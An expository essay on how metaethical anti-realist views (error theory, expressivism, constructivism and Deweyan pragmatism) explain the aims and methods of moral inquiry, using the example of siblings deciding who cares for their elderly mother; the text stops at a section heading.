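# How metaethical anti-realism explains the goals and methods of moral inquiry

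## What is moral inquiry, and what do anti-realists deny about it?

Moral inquiry is asking what is right, good or just and trying to answer by reflection, argument, evidence or experience. Most of it happens outside philosophy. Suppose a widow in her eighties can no longer live alone, and her three grown children meet to decide who should look after her. The elder son lives nearby and has a full-time job. His brother earns the most and offers money. Both assume that their younger sister, who is unmarried and works from home, will move in with their mother, but she asks why it should be her.

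Any theory of morality has to explain the ordinary discussion that follows. The siblings ask a question and assume that some answers are better than others. The elder brother starts the evening sure that his sister owes this to their mother and ends it unsure. They argue, and they accept only some considerations as reasons. That their mother is frightened at night is a good reason for someone to be there. "You're the girl" would have settled the matter in their grandparents' time, but neither brother is now willing to say it aloud. One brother admits that he was wrong, ten years earlier, to leave the same sister to care for their father in his last illness. The siblings expect their decision to bind all three of them, including the one who loses by it.

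The siblings might also test a principle, such as that whoever has the most time should do the most, against their judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever seems weaker. Philosophers call the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, a state in which judgements about cases, general principles and background beliefs support one another. If families have stopped handing this work to daughters by default, many people would call that moral progress, meaning a change for the better in moral beliefs, practices or institutions.

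Philosophers do not agree on a complete list of what needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* includes the features of moral language, the way moral considerations motivate people and the character of moral disagreement, and it describes the list as open-ended. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has worked on one such item, people's reluctance to defer to others on moral questions. The siblings would take a doctor's word on how fast their mother's illness will advance, but they would find it odd to take an ethicist's word on which of them should give up work.

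The siblings' question belongs to ethics, while the question of what they are doing when they ask it belongs to metaethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes the field as the study of what morality itself is, where other branches study what is moral. People who agree at one level may disagree at the other. For example, two people can hold opposed general theories of right action and still share a view of what kind of thing morality is.

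### The realist explanation

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes or practices. A realist can explain the family's evening simply. There is already a fact about who ought to care for the mother, or how the three should share the work, and they are trying to find it. Doubt makes sense because they may have missed it. The brother's admission makes sense because his earlier belief was false. The answer binds all three, whether they like it or not, because the same fact holds for all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026), much of realism's appeal is that people think they can discover that their disapproval, however genuine, was misguided, and it is not obvious how they could do so without some authoritative standard to get right.

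The important notion is mind-independence. A fact is mind-independent if it would hold whatever anyone thought, wanted or agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon even if everybody believes otherwise. Its value of $1,000, however, seems to depend on us, because the diamond would be worth more if everybody thought it was.

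Morality is less straightforward than the diamond, because almost every moral question involves minds. The mother's loneliness is a state of her mind, and it surely bears on what her children should do. Utilitarians judge actions entirely by the happiness they produce, which is a mental state, but it would be strange to call them anti-realists for that reason alone. Elizabeth Tropman proposed a narrower test in 2018. Roughly, a moral fact is objective if it does not depend *only* on somebody's actual or hypothetical attitudes towards the thing judged, or on somebody's beliefs about its moral standing. By this test, what the children should do can depend on their mother's loneliness and still be objective. But if the sister ought to move in only because the family approves of her moving in, the fact that she ought to is not objective. Some philosophers doubt that any such test will work. Gideon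 Rosen wrote in 1994 that every attempt he knew of to find the principle behind our intuitions about objectivity fails.

The realist explanation is simple, but realists must also explain what moral facts are, how people come to know them, and why a fact that is independent of everything the sister wants should have authority over what she does. J. L. Mackie and Gilbert Harman raised a related worry in 1977. Given their upbringing and culture, people would hold the same beliefs about right and wrong whether or not there were any moral facts, so the facts appear to explain nothing. Some realists reply that moral facts explain a good deal, as when Hitler's depravity explains what he did. Even if that reply works, realism does not guarantee that inquiry will succeed, because everyone can be wrong about facts that do not depend on what people think.

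### What anti-realists deny and what they keep

Moral anti-realists either deny that moral facts exist or hold that they exist but depend on minds.

People often confuse anti-realism with moral scepticism and moral relativism. Moral sceptics deny that anyone has moral knowledge, but an anti-realist need not agree. A person can know what a diamond is worth, and might know a mind-dependent moral fact in much the same way. Moral relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group. A relativist can also be a realist, for example by believing that different duties apply to different castes and that this is simply how the universe is.

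Error theorists agree with realists about what moral claims mean. When the sister says that her brothers wronged her, she is trying to state an objective fact. Error theorists think there are no such facts, so her claim is not true. Mackie, who coined the name "error theory", argued that moral talk commits speakers to objective demands on their conduct, and that nothing in our understanding of the natural world suggests such demands exist. Opponents can reject either premise. Error theorists do not conclude that neglecting one's mother is permissible, because that is also a moral claim and, in their view, equally untrue. They disagree about what to do with moral language. Fictionalists would keep using it without asserting moral claims, while abolitionists would mostly give it up.

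Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes akin to desires or plans, and that it is a mistake to think they describe anything. In A. J. Ayer's blunt version of 1936, saying that stealing money is wrong is like saying "Stealing money!" in a special tone of disapproval. The view is a form of non-cognitivism, the claim that moral judgements are not beliefs. Expressivists can explain why a sincere moral judgement tends to move people to act, and why moral quarrels are so heated and hard to end, since attitudes are clashing as well as opinions. Their best-known difficulty is the Frege-Geach problem, which concerns logic. A speaker can say "If leaving her alone at night is wrong, then talking your sister into leaving her alone is wrong" without disapproving of anything. Yet if the speaker adds that leaving her alone *is* wrong, it validly follows that talking your sister into it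 is wrong. It is hard to see how this could follow if "wrong" only vents disapproval.

Simon Blackburn's response is quasi-realism, the attempt to justify talk of moral truth, error and knowledge from an expressivist starting point. One way to do this is to argue that a sentence needs only the right grammar to be called true or false and used in reasoning, and that speakers who express their attitudes in such sentences don't commit themselves to a property of wrongness. If the attempt succeeds, the siblings can go on saying everything they said before, including "This would be wrong even if we all approved of it." But critics such as James Dreier ask what quasi-realists still deny once they are willing to assert every sentence that realists assert.

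Constructivists hold that what follows from a practical standpoint, or from a suitable procedure of reasoning, determines which moral claims are true. They accept that there are moral truths, and usually that we can know them, but deny that these truths are independent of the standpoint or procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) traces the term's entry into moral theory to lectures by John Rawls, published in 1980. It also reports Christine Korsgaard's contrast between this view and what she calls substantive realism. Substantive realists think that some procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track truths that already exist. Korsgaard holds instead that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them.

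T. M. Scanlon's account of right and wrong illustrates what such a procedure might be. He asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement, and counts an act as wrong if those principles prohibit it. The sister could presumably reject a principle that assigns all the care to whoever is unmarried. Scanlon thinks there is no deeper fact about correct moral principles behind that result, but he does not think that reasons in general are constructed this way.

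Constructivists disagree about whether everyone who reasons well will reach the same moral conclusions. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must, to be coherent, value humanity in themselves and in others. Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on the values they start with, and she accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, bent on maximising suffering, would have reason to torture people. Both views face an objection. If the truth depends on the verdict of a highly idealised reasoner, the sister may reasonably ask why she should care what that reasoner would think. If it depends on her own values, once they are made coherent, then she and her brothers may each be right relative to their own values and have nothing left to disagree about.

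### Is constructivism a form of anti-realism?

What anti-realists deny depends on how one defines realism, and reference works differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism defines it by whether moral claims purport to report facts and whether some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought as a further commitment that only some accounts add. Many constructivists could accept both defining claims and would then be realists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism follows tradition in reserving "realism" for views that include objectivity, and so counts constructivists as anti-realists. Constructivists also disagree about how to classify their view. David Copp calls his version realist, while Street calls hers anti-realist. Rawls presented constructivism as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism, and Korsgaard thinks both share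 the false assumption that moral concepts must work by representing something.

The stricter definition seems more useful for understanding inquiry. The realist explained the family's evening as a search for a fact that existed before they sat down. Constructivists reject that explanation as firmly as expressivists do, so both need a different one.

The unsettled vocabulary also affects how to read the best evidence on what philosophers believe. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, summarise the answers of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, and PhilPapers lists this as its most recent survey. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. On whether moral judgements are beliefs, 69% of 1,636 favoured cognitivism, the view that they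 are, and 21% non-cognitivism. A finer-grained question, which 1,024 answered, divided realists into naturalists, who think moral facts fit within the scientific picture of the world, and non-naturalists, who think they do not.

| View of morality | Accept or lean towards | Chose this view alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
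| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |

About 52% of respondents chose only one of the two realist options, compared with the 62% who chose realism when the only alternative was anti-realism. One plausible reason for the gap is that some constructivists consider themselves realists. The comparison is rough because fewer people answered the detailed question, and 18% of them gave some other answer or more than one. Either way, anti-realism is a large minority position among these philosophers.

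### Meaning, correctness and purpose

Arguments about realism tend to conflate three questions: what moral claims mean, what makes them correct (if anything does), and what inquiry into them is for. Answering one still leaves a good deal of choice in how to answer the others.

Expressivism is primarily a theory of meaning, while constructivism is mostly a theory of correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on constructivism, constructivists have yet to develop a distinctive account of what moral words mean. James Lenman holds both views. He takes moral judgements to express attitudes, and he uses a constructivist procedure of shared deliberation to work out which of those attitudes people can justify to one another.

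The question of purpose is the easiest to overlook. Some critics of realism argue that moral thought evolved because it promotes cooperation, so people have no grounds for thinking it tracks moral facts. David Enoch, a realist, replies that if cooperation and social bonds are valuable independently of what anyone thinks, then beliefs that evolved to promote them could well be true. Whether or not his reply succeeds, it shows that a claim about what moral thinking does for people does not settle what makes a moral belief correct.

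Error theory also leaves the goal of moral inquiry unexplained. Suppose that an error theorist convinced the three siblings that no moral claim is true. They would still have a mother who could not live alone, and the error theorist would not yet have explained what they had hoped to achieve by talking it over. Korsgaard comes closer to an explanation by suggesting that moral concepts set out solutions to practical problems. On her account, someone who calls an arrangement equitable is proposing a way to distribute goods, not naming a property of the arrangement. If she is right, the family has to work out how to share the care, and the answer need not exist before they begin.

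## What could moral inquiry aim at, if not at independent facts?

In *Moral Realism and the Incompletability of Morality*, Melis Erdur imagines that the correct answer to every moral question arrives, as if by telegraph, as soon as someone asks it. The answers cover reasons as well as verdicts. A man who asks whether to let someone die learns that he should. If he then asks whether it matters that the other person walked into the danger himself, he learns that it does not. With such a telegraph, the three siblings would not need to meet. One of them could ask who should care for their mother, and nobody would have to look at her or hear what the sister thinks.

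Erdur suggests that this ought to be heaven for a realist. If inquiry aims at correct answers that were there all along, the people in her story have everything it could give them. But she thinks they lack the most important thing, which she calls wakefulness. To be wakeful is to pay attention to life and to other people without assuming in advance what could matter about them, much as we can't know beforehand what someone will say in a real conversation. Someone could reach the realists' goal without being wakeful, so in her view realists promote a bad moral ideal. She does not claim to prove that wakefulness has this value, because nothing more basic supports a fundamental value. She can only describe the case and hope that readers recognise what is missing.

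She claims that people should not regard the question as finished once they have acted, but she does not ask them to deliberate for ever before acting. The siblings have to decide fairly soon, and a person in mortal danger has to decide in seconds.

A realist can reply that inquiry aims at understanding as well as at correct answers. Erdur's own example in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, of a man who kills an attacker in self-defence, illustrates the difference. Suppose that the killing was not wrong. An observer who thinks it was not wrong because it happened on a Tuesday has reached the right verdict but does not understand why it is right. An observer who mentions self-defence understands more, and one who can explain why self-defence matters understands more again. The people with the telegraph may be like the first observer, even though it sends them reasons too. They could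 receive "Because it was self-defence" as one more message without knowing how it bears on the next case. If so, they do not understand how the moral facts fit together, and a realist can still hold that those facts are fully independent. The same reply would explain why the siblings would find it odd to take an ethicist's word for what they should do.

Erdur would probably not be satisfied. She considers a realist who adds attentiveness to the goals of inquiry, and answers that a person who already has the truth has no reason to keep attending to the circumstances. She could say something similar about understanding. If people can finish acquiring it, in principle the telegraph could deliver it too.

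But it is less clear that *inquiry* would then lack anything. A realist can agree that a son who consults the telegraph without looking at his mother fails her. His failure is a fault in him as a son, and it does not show that he was wrong to think his question had an answer. Erdur's reply to this kind of objection is that there cannot be morally inconvenient facts about morality. On this view, if it would be bad to think of moral truth as something people could acquire once and for all, then moral truth is not like that. Few realists will accept this, since they believe moral truth is independent even of what it would be good to believe.

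The thought experiment is more convincing as a test of proposals about what inquiry is for, and it applies to anti-realist proposals too. If the goal is a list of acceptable rules or a tidy ordering of one's own values, a telegraph could presumably send that. Erdur mostly sets anti-realism aside because she doubts that keeping track of one's own attitudes would make moral inquiry worth taking seriously.

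### Standards that people can share

Expressivists start from what people already care about. *The That* (Lenman 2018) retells a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare about a young Swiss lodger who read Camus's *L'Étranger* and became convinced that nothing mattered. Hare explained that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and that the lodger was plainly concerned about many things. The lodger's real task was to put those concerns in some order.

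Lenman accepts this starting point but thinks that nobody can do much of the ordering alone, because much of what people care about is how they live together. The sister wants her evenings free, but she also wants to belong to a family that would not take them from her without a good reason, and she cannot bring that about by thinking on her own.

Lenman has been developing this idea since at least 2007, when he argued in *What Is Moral Inquiry?* that moral inquiry is politics. In *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology* (2015), he starts from a desire he thinks nearly everyone has, to live in ways they can accept on reflection and keep accepting throughout their lives. People also want to live together on terms they can all accept and justify to each other. On his view, moral inquiry is the attempt to find such terms, and it is closer to seeking political agreement than to the scientific study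 of an independent part of reality. He thinks it is a deep but contingent fact that people want this, and that reason does not require them to.

Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, offers a more exact formula. To call something a moral reason for a person to act is to favour letting it guide our deliberation and action in pursuit of the concerns it bears on. We favour this because we might all, insofar as we are reasonable, agree to endorse it and those concerns as able to withstand scrutiny in light of our other reasons. When the sister claims that their mother's fear at night is a reason for somebody to sleep in the house, she is, on Lenman's account, backing that fear as a consideration that should guide the three of them, rather than describing a moral fact that connects fear with duty. She also thinks that her brothers, if they are reasonable, can back it too.

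Lenman treats moral intuitions the same way. He takes his strong intuition that torture is wrong to mean that he is deeply unwilling to accept any norms for his society that permit it. Anyone who wants to live in a moral community with him has to deal with that unwillingness until they persuade him to drop it. Whereas scientists have to answer to observation, Lenman has to answer to other people in his moral theorising, provided that they are willing to engage with him reasonably. When this process breaks down, he thinks people have failed politically to get the shared standards they needed, rather than failed to find something out.

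Lenman supports this picture with a remark Bernard Williams made in 1985. People who test moral theories against their intuitions often hear the objection that those intuitions are only local beliefs and may be incorrect. Williams replied that this objection misses the point if they are looking for a theory of ethical life for themselves. In that case, they need intuitions that are their own ("that they should be ours," in Williams's words), rather than intuitions that are correct in some ultimate sense.

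The remark changes the role of intuitions. If they express what each person can live with, a settlement has to take account of them to suit the people it is for. The siblings could not solve their problem by adopting their grandparents' convictions, however well those convictions fitted together, because the siblings have to live with the result. Local bias in intuitions would be a defect if their role were instead to detect moral facts.

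### Does agreement make a practice right?

One worry is that "ours" covers prejudices too. If moral inquiry aims at agreement, it may seem that whatever a community agrees on is right, including slavery in the American South before the Civil War.

Lenman starts from the fact that nobody enters a moral conversation without any standards. He imagines a community meeting at which one member proposes a rule against hitting children. At first, "It is wrong to hit children" expresses this member's refusal to accept norms that allow it. If the others come to agree, the community has, as he puts it, banked the rule. Saying the same words then affirms and enforces a rule everyone has accepted, as when a parent says that in this house we do not hit children. People can reopen any banked rule, but not all of them at once, because they need some standards to judge the others.

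This gives critics of a community standards to appeal to. Lenman quotes Janet Radcliffe Richards, who observed that feminists reached their first conclusions by showing that familiar beliefs about women failed standards of evidence and morality that most of their opponents already accepted. The same thing happened on a smaller scale among the siblings. Neither brother will now say "You're the girl", presumably because both already believe that a person who carries a burden is owed a better reason than that.

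The answer works well when a community's practices violate standards it accepts. It helps less when the practices and standards are consistent, and Street's view has the same difficulty.

David Enoch raised a different problem, about compromise. When two friends merely have different preferences, such as tennis or a film, they should look for an impartial way to choose rather than insist. If moral judgements are a kind of desire, people in a moral dispute should apparently do the same, yet most of us think that an opponent of torture may refuse to compromise with a torturer. Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, defends expressivism against this argument, partly by analogy with political disputes. The analogy seems apt, because someone who campaigns for a law has a desire about how everyone should live, and nobody expects her to settle the matter by tossing a coin. The analogy also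 fits Lenman's account of his own intuition about torture, which he continues to rely on until somebody talks him out of it. But then seeking agreement cannot mean wanting it whatever the terms.

Lenman also leaves open who belongs to the "we" whose agreement counts. In the family's case, the mother has the most at stake. If she had dementia and could not take part, her children might reach an arrangement that each could justify to the other two but that treated her badly. Lenman could reply that reasonable people who care about her would not accept it. That is plausible, but "reasonable" would then already have a good deal of moral content.

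Lenman is openly taking a moral position when he says that inquirers should answer to one another. Suppose someone proposes that everybody defer to his superior wisdom, and is prepared to force them if they refuse. Expressivism is a theory of what moral judgements are, and Lenman thinks it provides no objection to this proposal. His own objections are moral. This brings him surprisingly close to Erdur, who also thinks that a claim about the aim of moral inquiry is itself a moral claim. It also limits what his account explains, because the aim he describes may be one that decent people should have without being the aim of everyone who asks a moral question.

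Lenman (2024) defends these ideas at book length in *The Possibility of Moral Community*. He argues that there could be a community of rational creatures somewhat like ourselves who aim to live by shared standards, expect one another to share that aim, and hold people responsible when they fall short. The existence of such a community would not depend on robust realism about norms. In a summary written while he was planning the book (UKRI, *The Possibility of Moral Community*), Lenman describes two supposed obstacles to moral community. Some philosophers think that moral concepts have no authority without independent moral facts, and some think that nobody is responsible for anything without a kind of free will that is hard to reconcile with a scientific picture of human beings. Lenman wanted to show that people can do without both such facts and this kind of free will. He gives a short account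 of the finished book in *Précis of The Possibility of Moral Community* (2026), published in *Analysis*.

Lenman can say more about what the telegraph leaves out than a realist who cares only about correct answers. Suppose the siblings learned from the telegraph which arrangement they would all accept after a long and honest talk. That would be useful, but they would not yet have agreed to anything, just as a correct forecast of a treaty does not bind the countries concerned. Each of them would still have to adopt the arrangement and be ready to defend it to the others. Lenman adds that a community will no doubt never reach an ideal equilibrium, and perhaps never should, since reflection is itself a central human good.

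### What follows from one's own values

Sharon Street's constructivism gives inquiry a more personal goal. On her 2008 definition, which Lenman quotes, X is a reason for a person to do Y if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Surviving this scrutiny is what makes the judgement correct, not just evidence that it is correct. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from a later, more general statement of her view, that a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view.

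Such an inquirer can still discover things. Suppose the elder brother believes daughters owe their parents more care than sons do. He also believes that his sister's work matters as much as his own, and that nobody should have to carry a burden because of an accident of birth. When he considers these beliefs together, he may find that he can no longer hold the first. If so, it was false even while he was sure of it, and he had a reason to do his share before he noticed it.

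Street's case for thinking about value in this way draws on evolution. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. These truths include what people have reason to do as well as what is right and wrong. The attitudes include desires, feelings of approval and considered judgements.

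Street begins with the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that took danger to their lives as a reason to press ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon have died out. People almost everywhere believe that they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and that a good turn deserves another. Hardly anyone believes that altruism deserves punishment, although such a belief is logically possible. Chimpanzees seem to feel a pull towards helping those who have helped them, which suggests that some of these tendencies are older than language. Street thinks that people inherit basic inclinations, which culture and reflection then shape, rather than whole moral judgements. If human beings had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered judgements about killing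 the young would presumably be different. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and presents her argument as conditional on the broad outline being correct.

A realist has to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths about value. One option is to say that they are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever values helped them reproduce, and if that had nothing to do with the truth, then most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken. She finds this conclusion far-fetched and expects realists to agree.

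The realist may object that people have been reflecting on their values for thousands of years, and perhaps this has corrected them. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence. But people reflect on one value by assessing it in light of others, and natural selection shaped those too. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

The other option is to claim that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Derek Parfit suggested something like this about our ability to respond to reasons. Street calls this the tracking account, and points out that it is a scientific hypothesis and so has to compete with others. She proposes instead the adaptive link account, in which evaluative judgements helped our ancestors by connecting their circumstances to useful responses. The judgement that a favour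 is a reason to return it connects being helped with helping back, and is useful in the same way as the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The truth of the judgement plays no part in this explanation. Street thinks that her account assumes less, is clearer, and does more to explain why people hold these values rather than others.

If neither option works, realists cannot explain why our values would be even roughly right. Anti-realists like Street avoid the problem by holding that what is valuable for people depends on the values they have. Evolution helped to give people those values, but on this view it did not have to match them to any independent facts.

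Realists have contested both halves of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account against the three main objections to it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers whether a particular normative claim is true. If it is, he argues, realists can defend the first option, and if it is false they can defend the second, so the dilemma raises no new problem for them in either case. Enoch's reply that cooperation may be valuable whatever anyone thinks applies here too, but Street can object that this is one of the beliefs in question. Realists may answer that nobody can assess all their values at once without relying on some of them, and Street accepts this point.

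Street's dilemma counts against the view that moral inquiry detects independent facts, but it does not support constructivism in particular, because expressivists can avoid it too. Error theorists do not need to avoid it, because they already accept a more sceptical conclusion than the one Street finds far-fetched.

### A coherent agent with cruel values

The usual test case for Street's view is Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula. Street accepts that he has reasons to torture people. Caligula knows every relevant fact, makes no mistakes in reasoning and has no other value that conflicts with his cruelty, so his reflection is flawless as inquiry.

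Street wrote a 2009 paper about such "ideally coherent eccentrics" and the contingency of what matters. On her view, Caligula's victims still have excellent reasons to stop him, and so does nearly everyone else, because their values condemn what he does. Actual cruel people are also rarely so coherent. A man who torments his sister usually resents being tormented himself, wants somebody's respect, and tells himself stories about why she deserves the treatment, so moral inquiry has plenty to examine in his case.

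But the test concerns a Caligula whose values are coherent, and in that case Street's account has a real drawback. Most people think that he is wrong about how to treat others, not merely that his values are dangerous and unlike theirs. On Street's account, he has made no mistake about his own reasons. A realist can say that he has reasons he will never recognise, which would not change his behaviour but does match what people ordinarily mean when they condemn him. Korsgaard can also say that he is mistaken, because she argues that he must value humanity. If that argument fails, as Street thinks it does, constructivists must either accept Caligula's reasons or build some moral content into the standpoint from which they start.

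The same view may also provide too few reasons. Someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even when it would require no sacrifice from him, apparently has no reason to do so unless his other values imply one. When someone's values are incoherent, it may also be indeterminate what follows from their standpoint. This problem is more common than cases like Caligula's, because most people's values are incoherent in places.

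Lenman objects instead that Street's position is unstable. She thinks that judging something to be a reason is a state of mind distinct from both ordinary belief and desire, and that philosophers cannot explain it in other terms. Lenman asks what this state is. If it is a belief, she needs to explain what the person believes, which was the original question. If it is more like a desire, her view seems to fit most naturally with expressivism. Lenman finds the view attractive when restated in expressivist terms, and he develops his own account of morality from it largely by changing "my reasons" to "our reasons".

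By Lenman's standard, Caligula has not succeeded at *moral* inquiry, because he has nothing to offer his victims that they could reasonably accept. He may not care, and Lenman has already conceded that reason does not compel anyone to want to live on shared terms. The two philosophers therefore differ less about what Caligula can be persuaded of than about whether what he is doing counts as moral inquiry.

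Some constructivists try to close the gap between one person's values and everyone's. Jocelyn Maclure defends a version of Street's Humean constructivism that gives a larger role to what people have worked out together over history. This seems right about where most people's values come from, but it is less clear that it helps with someone who inherits the shared values and then coherently rejects them.

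### Making morality after error theory

For Mackie, an error theorist, moral inquiry can aim at useful rules even if it cannot aim at moral truths. He wrote in 1977 that morality is "not to be discovered but to be made", and that people have to decide which moral stands to take. Drawing heavily on Hobbes and Hume, he argued that people need rules that allow them to live together, because their sympathies are limited and they often want the same scarce things.

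Lenman notes that Mackie's remark puzzled Simon Blackburn, because if moral claims are in error, making a morality looks like choosing to be mistaken. Later error theorists have proposed several ways to avoid this problem.

If the siblings followed the abolitionists, they could still say what they wanted, what their mother needed and what each was prepared to do, but they would give up words such as "owe" and "unfair". Some abolitionists think that quarrels would be easier to settle without such words. That is doubtful in this family's case, because the sister's complaint is that the arrangement is unfair, and "I would rather not" is a much weaker objection.

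Conservationists, such as Jonas Olson, recommend that people keep their moral beliefs in everyday life and only in more detached moments recall that these beliefs are untrue. The beliefs then continue to influence conduct, but people have to believe in everyday life what they deny when doing philosophy.

Fictionalists, of whom Richard Joyce is the best known, think "You owe it to her" would work like a line in a story that the whole family has decided to act out. Joyce's main argument is that the fiction would help counter weakness of will. People who know that keeping their commitments is in their interest are still good at finding exceptions, and the thought that they *must* keep them makes those exceptions harder to justify to themselves.

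Lenman (2014), in *Ethics Without Errors*, objects that the pretence is redundant. If a set of norms is the most useful one available, its usefulness is reason enough to adopt it, without an invented realist justification. Suppose the siblings take turns staying with their mother because this keeps her safe without exhausting any of them. They already have a reason to stick to the rota, and pretending that it also meets an objective moral demand does not strengthen the case for it.

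Joyce's argument is about motivation, however, and a person can have a sufficient reason to act without being motivated to do so. Lenman's best response is probably that people have real attitudes that can motivate them. The brother who thinks of skipping his turn, for example, cares about his family's rules and about what he could say to his sister afterwards. Whether such attitudes keep people to their commitments better than a fiction would is partly a question for psychology, but a fiction seems unlikely to work well for people who remind themselves that it is one.

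The remaining possibility is to replace moral claims with something similar that does not contain the error. Blackburn's thought experiment, as Lenman tells it, shows how little might have to change. Someone is convinced by Mackie and gives up moralising. She still cares what kind of person she is and what rules her society has, and she still has to discuss these things with people who care about them differently. Blackburn calls this activity "shmoralizing". The old language of morals turns out to suit it almost perfectly, so she may wonder whether people were shmoralizing all along.

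An error theorist can insist that they were not, because ordinary speakers meant to state objective facts and the shmoralizer does not. But this is a disagreement about what moral words used to mean. An error theorist who favours replacement and an expressivist such as Lenman could agree almost completely on what to do next. Both would tell the siblings to keep talking, and neither would expect them to discover a fact that existed before they started.

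### Where the aims conflict

Anti-realists can therefore offer at least three goals in place of independent facts: coherence among one person's values, agreement within a community, and rules that work. In an easy case, the same decision serves all three. The siblings might settle on a rota that fits what each of them cares about, can be justified by each to the others, and keeps their mother safe.

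Coherence and agreement conflict when one person's settled values are unacceptable to everyone else. Suppose the elder brother's belief about daughters does survive reflection, because his other values support it. His inquiry is then complete by Street's standard, since he has found out what he has reason to think, but not by Lenman's, since he still has to find something to say to his sister that she could accept.

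Agreement also conflicts with usefulness. All three siblings might be able to justify an equal division of the nights, but it might work badly because one brother sleeps through his mother's calls. The old custom of leaving such work to daughters was quite an effective way to care for a great many elderly people, so a theorist who asked only whether the rule worked might recommend it, although the daughters had good grounds to refuse. A rule can also be useful to a family as a whole without giving the person who loses by it any reason, from her own standpoint, to comply.

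Lenman's formula combines two of these goals by requiring agreement on reasons that also stand up to scrutiny in the light of other reasons, but it does not rank the goals for cases where people cannot achieve both. Mackie's proposal leaves open what a rule is supposed to achieve and for whom, and nobody can tell whether a rule works without knowing this. John Dewey and Philip Kitcher, who treat moral inquiry as a way of solving problems, have to begin with that question.

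## How does moral inquiry work as problem-solving?

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that the purpose of a moral rule is to solve the problem that made people look for one. He saw the United States change from a farming country into an industrial one, and he doubted that inherited morals or traditional moral philosophy could deal with the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he gave up the search for a supreme principle or ultimate end and looked for a method of improving value judgements. Philip Kitcher later built on Dewey's approach and added a theory of why humans have morality.

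### Dewey's pattern of inquiry

On Dewey's account, people mostly act from habit, and the most important habits are customs that a group passes on to its children. A custom usually begins as a way to meet a need, but people may keep it long after they have forgotten the need or the circumstances have changed. They start to reflect when the habit stops working, or when they have to get along with people with different habits.

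The siblings' family customarily leaves the care of parents to daughters, and nobody discussed this until the sister asked why she should do it. At first the three of them have only a troubled situation. They feel awkward and resentful but don't yet know exactly what is wrong.

The siblings then need to diagnose the problem. One brother might say that nobody is free at night. The sister might say that everyone takes her time for granted. A paid night nurse would solve the brother's problem, but not the sister's if her brothers still expected her to do everything else. Dewey treated any such diagnosis as provisional. A doctor whose treatment fails may have to reconsider what the patient has, and the siblings may likewise find that they have been solving the wrong problem.

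Next, somebody proposes a rule or practice, such as taking turns to stay the night. The siblings can first imagine how it would work. Dewey (1922), in *Human Nature and Conduct*, called deliberation "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing courses of action. The elder brother pictures himself driving to work after a broken night, and the sister pictures her brothers finding excuses. Rehearsal takes little effort, but it covers only the consequences somebody thinks of, so at some point they have to try the rota in practice.

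Dewey saw the judgement that they ought to take turns as a hypothesis. It predicts what will happen if they do, and it predicts that they will value the result. A month of broken nights could count against either prediction. Arguing beforehand can make the rota plausible, but Dewey thought only living with it could confirm it, and only until circumstances changed.

The last stage is revision, and the siblings may revise their ends as well as their rule. Dewey rejected the usual picture of practical reasoning, in which people fix a goal and then look for the best way to reach it. He thought this was irrational because people do not know what a goal is worth until they know what it takes to get there and what else will follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry develops an example of a walker who comes to a deep ditch on her way to a lake. She finds only a narrow log to cross it,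 remembers that her balance is poor, and decides that the lake is not so attractive after all. The siblings may likewise begin by aiming to keep their mother in her own home. If they find after a month of the rota that she is lonely there all day, however well they cover the nights, they may decide that company matters more to her than the house.

Dewey thought that people deliberating often have to decide how much each consideration counts as they go along, rather than just adding up preferences they already had. For example, a man who always buys cheap, durable suits may need one for interviews for a much better job. He can't rely on his old priorities to decide how much to pay for style this time, because they suited a different life.

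Kellogg (2022) gives a public example in a review titled *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*. When Jack Kevorkian helped patients to die in the United States, people on both sides at first argued about whether a death was suicide or homicide, and set personal autonomy against the right to life. Kellogg thinks Kevorkian's conviction in 1999 opened the subject to other considerations. Twenty-five years later, a number of legal regimes allowed assisted death under special conditions. He describes the issue as not settled, but much more stable than abortion. In his view, the change was partly in the terms of the debate and the habits behind people's preferences, and he doubts conversation alone would have changed them.

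This pattern gives Dewey a reply to Erdur's telegraph, which correctly answered any moral question it was sent. The siblings could not have sent it the right question at the start, because they learned what their problem was partly by trying to solve it. Dewey also valued the learning itself, and thought that asking to skip to the end and see what is ultimately valuable amounts to asking to skip human life.

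### What counts as a successful trial?

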